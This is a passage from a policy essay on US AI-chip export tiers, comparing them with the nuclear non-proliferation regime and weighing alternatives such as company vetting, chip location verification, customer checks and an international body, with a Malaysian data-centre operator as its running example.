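The 1967 cutoff is a poor guide to how responsibly a government will handle a bomb. But nobody can bargain over it, and it put the Soviet Union and China in the same class as the United States. The Framework's criteria could have produced a fairer list than a date, because a country can improve its export controls but cannot change when it first tested a bomb. BIS lost that advantage because it did not show how it had applied the criteria, and every country it favoured was an American partner.

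The five recognized nuclear states have a mediocre record on disarmament, but they made a written promise, and non-nuclear states hold them to it at every treaty meeting. Tier 2 governments had no similar promise to cite, because the United States did not commit to limiting its own use of the chips or to sharing what it used them to make.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because the treaty withholds a weapon and the tiers rationed a general-purpose technology. An H100 is more like a reactor than a bomb, and the treaty lets suppliers sell reactors and their fuel to non-nuclear states if the IAEA can inspect. On that model, a data centre in Nairobi could buy as many chips as it could afford, provided it let inspectors in.

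A defender of the tiers could reply that inspectors can weigh uranium, but a cluster that trains a harmless model one month may train a dangerous one the next. The nuclear order has a similar difficulty with enrichment plants, which can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Suppliers have moved towards ranking countries for access to enrichment. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation, while the countries that already enrich, most of them rich and powerful, still do so. Tannenwald writes that to non-nuclear states this looks like the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge behind them. The Framework's limits on training frontier models outside Tier 1 are closer to this practice than to the treaty. But enrichment is a narrow activity that most countries can do without, and restricting it offers no precedent for capping the chips that a bank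 or a hospital uses.

### Belfield's conditional access

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes borrowing the treaty's conditions of supply but not its fixed classes. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the paper before the Framework appeared and posted it online in July 2025.

Under the proposal, governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home by requiring companies to assess risks, protect model weights and submit to independent tests. An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards, check that countries followed them, and promote wider access to AI. Finally, members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that failed could change its rules and apply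 again. Small purchases would mostly be exempt.

Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce this because chips go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile, and because few companies make them. He says the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

The proposal meets several objections to the tiers. A country's access would depend on what it did about a stated danger, so Portugal could qualify on the same terms as Germany, and an embargo on rifles would not disqualify Haiti. Every government would know how to gain access. Inspection could also be fairer than under the nuclear treaty, since inspectors would concentrate on the largest clusters, many of which belong to American companies. For that to happen, the United States would have to accept inspections that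 the treaty never required of it.

Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide between states, as they do in the nuclear treaty, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access. He answers that export controls already affect the whole market and have support from both American parties, and that his scheme would at least give China a way to regain access. This answer is reasonable for anyone who expects the controls to stay, but it does not show that the controls are justified.

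It also leaves open who would write the standards. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China, and the agreement needs only a handful of producing countries to participate actively, all of them US partners. He expects other states to join to keep their access to chips, whether or not they agreed with the scheme at first. That is a weaker form of consent than the treaty's. A compliance test written by US allies could also become a test of friendship with the United States, unless the countries that have to pass it help to write it and can appeal against the result.

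Companies would still depend on their governments, as with national validation under the Framework. Nobody in a country without a law on frontier AI could place a large order, and a poor country might take years to build a regulator that satisfied the agency. Belfield also judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, which is hard to maintain after Epoch's later estimate. His plan includes a chip registry and random audits, but a country with excellent rules for testing models could still have a careless customs service.

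Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

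## Could dangerous uses be controlled without ranking countries?

A Malaysian company that needs chips next year cannot wait decades for an international agency. But officials have other ways to keep chips from smugglers and hostile armies besides ranking countries. They could vet companies, set conditions that any government can meet, or use technical checks on the chips and the people who rent them. An international body could also write the criteria, as Belfield proposes. Ranking countries is harder to justify if a less unequal method works about as well.

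A Malaysian-owned data-centre operator in Johor might want to buy 5,000 H100s and rent most of them to local banks and hospitals, and 500 to a Chinese online shop. Its supplier has needed a licence for such a sale since 19 November 2026. The shop's 500 are below the remote-access limit of about 760 H100s, but BIS still requires the operator to find out who owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

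The wait for a licence could be long. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow even the exports the US government wants. An American-owned competitor next door can buy the same chips without a licence, as long as its supplier reports the sale.

### Vetting companies

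BIS could instead publish one security standard and apply it to every large foreign buyer, whether in Johor, Frankfurt or São Paulo. The Framework's validation schemes also vetted companies, but gave better terms to those based in Tier 1 countries.

The Johor operator would submit its ownership records, its directors' names, and the chips' destination address and intended use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that for high-risk orders, exporters should screen this information with commercial software that traces hidden links between companies. The paper defines high risk by warning signs in the order, such as a purchase too big for the buyer's business, so the operator's nationality would not trigger the extra checks. Auditors could later confirm that the chips had arrived at the address and stayed there. The table gives the paper's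 ratings of several methods, which are based on judgement, not tests.

| Method | In use for export controls or similar purposes? | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on a buyer's owners and business | Yes | Medium | Cannot monitor the chips after the sale |
| Visits to the data centre | Yes | High | Takes a lot of staff |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | In similar forms | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
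| Demands to return randomly chosen chips | No | High | Needs a chip registry and trained staff at embassies |
| Timing signals from the chip | No | High | Does not work during shipping and storage |

Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check the people they meet against those credentials and confirm that the machines work.

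For a return request, BIS would choose chips by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send them to a US embassy or consulate. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from Shanghai in time. An honest operator would have little trouble, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year. At that rate, the operator in Johor would replace about 22 of its 5,000 chips a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting return requests in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. This would create another country list, but sending back a few chips is a much lighter burden than waiting for permission to buy all 5,000.

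BIS cannot do all this alone. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, more than twice its earlier budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose that importers hire private auditors whom BIS would accredit and oversee. No accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would also have a reason to be lenient with the importers who pay them, so BIS would have to repeat some inspections itself and expel auditing firms that missed obvious problems.

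A common standard would still favour big companies. If security and audits cost each operator a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be $400 a chip for an operator in Johor with 5,000 chips, but $4 a chip for a cloud company with 500,000. Most companies of that size are American. BIS could reduce the gap by requiring less of smaller buyers and accepting one inspection for several purposes.

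For controlling diversion, company vetting is probably the closest substitute for the five-country licence, under which officials already review buyers one by one. The main political difficulty is that equal treatment would also bring new paperwork for German and Polish buyers, who now need no licence.

### Conditions that any government can meet

Vetting a company does not make customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport inspect shipments. Washington could keep rules that vary by country but tie them to what governments do. It might require a customs service to inspect a stated share of outgoing server shipments, prosecutors to follow up evidence within a stated time, and large data centres to register their chips. Chip exports to countries that met these conditions would need no licences. Officials would review every country each year and give written reasons for any change.

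Malaysia has already started on some of this. The government is considering a law to supervise data centres and is investigating alleged re-exports, according to *The Star*. The news site AsiaOne reported that the trade minister has told operators to comply with the American rule. Officials are also preparing an advisory for operators, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The *New York Times* had reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

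None of these steps brings Malaysia measurably closer to leaving BIS's list, because BIS has published no conditions for leaving. If BIS published conditions, the Johor operator would still need a licence today, but it could see what the Malaysian government still had to do and press the government to do it.

The conditions would have to be based on good measures. The share of shipments that officers open measures effort better than the number of seizures does, and random audits of chips already in the country would give some idea of how many go missing.

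This alternative needs no new technology, and BIS used a simple version of it when it exempted countries with matching controls from its Russia rules. But passing laws and training customs officers takes time and money, and poorer countries have less to spend. An honest company would also remain restricted if its government did nothing, so companies would need a way to qualify individually through vetting.

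Officials could also write neutral-looking conditions to produce a list they had already chosen. If Washington required membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, it would exclude all five countries in the November rule without naming them. It would also exclude Taiwan and Israel but admit Russia. Malaysia could not qualify by reforming its customs service, because existing members, including Russia, have to agree before a new one can join.

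One safeguard is to use only conditions that a government can meet by its own actions, and to publish the results for friendly countries as well. The United States itself would not meet a condition that barred domestic sales to affiliates of blacklisted companies, since Aivres is one such affiliate.

### How a chip can show where it is

Technical checks could give Washington evidence about the operator's chips without relying on its paperwork or its government. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. Measuring delays is less precise but harder to cheat:

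1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies it, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways. The chip can therefore be no farther from the landmark than:

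Maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor operator's chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even a radio signal travelling straight at the speed of light would take about 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

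A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS found that signals took about as long to travel between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times farther away. It estimates that delay-based methods are accurate to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the network and the calculation. It thought chips near a landmark might fail the check more than half the time under the strictest assumption about signal speed.

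Researchers have improved on this in small tests and simulations. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), timing accepted the true data-centre location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones. *5G CATS* (2026) simulated a check over a mobile network that caught every attempt to relay signals over 300 km of fibre. If a chip misses a check, the design suspends it until it passes another, because permanently disabling chips after one late reply would also penalise honest owners.

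Johor is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a Vietnamese operator's chips there would have to respond to a local landmark server within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that they were not in China. Chips whose location was correctly declared would miss this limit more often than those in Johor would miss theirs, so their owners would face more inspections because of where they are.

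Smugglers could attack the system in other ways:

- They could extract a chip's secret key and have a machine in Johor answer for a chip in Shanghai.
- They could take over landmarks. In one experiment that IAPS describes, an attacker who controlled a third of them could move a device's apparent position by about 700 km.
- They could leave chips switched off in a warehouse, where they cannot answer at all. A registry would help, since officials could then investigate any chip that missed its first check.

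Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is very little compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, is more cautious. It recommends timing checks, with some physical inspections to follow up leads, but calls the cost "non-trivial" and says the shortcomings have received too little attention.

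The system also raises privacy and sovereignty concerns. Washington would learn where Malaysia's large clusters are without having to share any information about American ones. CSET suggests that an independent organisation certified by BIS should run the servers. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but Washington would still choose the organisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own position and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This would address much of the privacy concern, but it needs more secure hardware than today's chips have.

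### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would have the Commerce Secretary require exporters to use a method of checking where AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Location signals are one option, but the Johor operator might face periodic inspections instead.

The committee's text, which the blogger Laiba Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Secretary a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, twice as long as in the first version. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for a study and two more to require them. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to prepare, and the Super Micro allegations support her objection.

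The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also let companies headquartered in the United States certify that they still controlled their chips. If Congress kept that option, the American company next door could certify its own control, while the Malaysian operator would need an inspector or a location check. The rules could therefore be unequal even if the technology were the same for everyone.

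In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. It has objected to building "kill switches" into chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could impair a chip.

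The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, said that a major Senate amendment would include it and two other chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures that committee members want in the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

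### Checking who rents the chips

A chip can be in its approved location and still be used by a customer the controls are meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would not have exposed the arrangement in Johor that the *New York Times* reported.

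The November rule already requires customer checks everywhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who borrowed the idea from banking. Cloud companies would identify their large customers, the people behind them and their intended uses. The Johor operator would have to find out whether the online shop was renting for itself or for someone else.

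An operator could also measure how much computing each customer does. Avellar and Grunewald calculate this by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the time in seconds and the number of chips. A customer running 500 H100s at 40% of peak speed for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 1.5% of a training run of 10^26 operations. But if the customer did the same with 70 other operators, the total would be more than 10^26. The operators would have to share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud.

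Operators can do some of this now. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the use of existing billing records as ready and says customer identification needs more work but no basic research. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Customer checks also conflict with privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that they are incompatible with existing privacy rules, and doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. A Malaysian hospital, for example, may not want its cloud provider to report its activity to a foreign government. Counting a customer's computing operations is less intrusive than reading its data, and a size threshold would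 exempt most customers.

These checks would apply equally to Malaysian, German and American operators, but customers would still face different rules depending on their country, since the November limit applies to companies based in China but not to those based in India. Small operators would also find the checks harder to afford than Amazon or Microsoft.

### Criteria from an international body

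An international body could set the standard instead of Washington. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry and customer checks, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its goal is to let governments halt dangerous training runs, which would take much more intrusive controls than stopping smugglers.

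The Chemical Weapons Convention treats countries more equally than the nuclear treaty does. It bans the weapons for every member, allows inspections of chemical plants in all of them, and bars members from selling the most sensitive chemicals to non-members. Under a similar system for chips, the same inspectors would visit the Johor operator and its American neighbour, and BIS would accept their findings.

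Another precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. A listed country agrees to a plan of reforms and leaves the list once it has carried them out. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in 2022 and left in 2024. But about 40 members set the standards for some 200 countries and territories, and a country's power still seems to affect how it is treated. In 2016 the organisation found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying the owners of companies, but it has never put the country on the list.

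No such body exists for AI chips, so the Johor operator could not use this route in 2026. Governments would need years to negotiate one, and Washington would have to give up some control. Ansari also warns that the technology most useful for an ambitious treaty is the least mature. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A body that dealt only with smuggling could start with inspections and customer checks.

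A chip agency might still have to judge countries. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA, which had concentrated on inspecting declared facilities, missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA later began using information about a state as a whole to decide how to inspect it. A chip agency would probably do the same, but it could send more inspectors to a risky country without refusing sales to honest buyers there.

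### What the alternatives cannot yet do

Defenders of country rules can argue that most of these checks detect a diverted chip only after it has gone. The United States cannot retrieve a server from Shanghai, and the Chip Security Act would not require a way to switch it off. A licence requirement lets an official stop a suspicious order before it ships. Company vetting can also do this, but only if BIS or accredited auditors have enough staff to cover large orders everywhere.

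None of the four alternatives can stop a government from seizing an operator's servers or expelling inspectors. That risk still justifies strict rules for governments likely to misuse chips, but it is a weak reason to apply them to Malaysia or Brazil.

Country rules also take effect quickly. BIS's licence requirement for five countries applied from the day it was published, while the alternatives need auditors, landmarks, laws or treaties. Speed matters more if, as the Carnegie Endowment argues, smuggling moves from country to country. The need for speed is a fair reason to begin with licences where there is evidence of diversion, but not to keep them indefinitely. While the licences are in force, BIS could start accrediting auditors and publish conditions for leaving the list.
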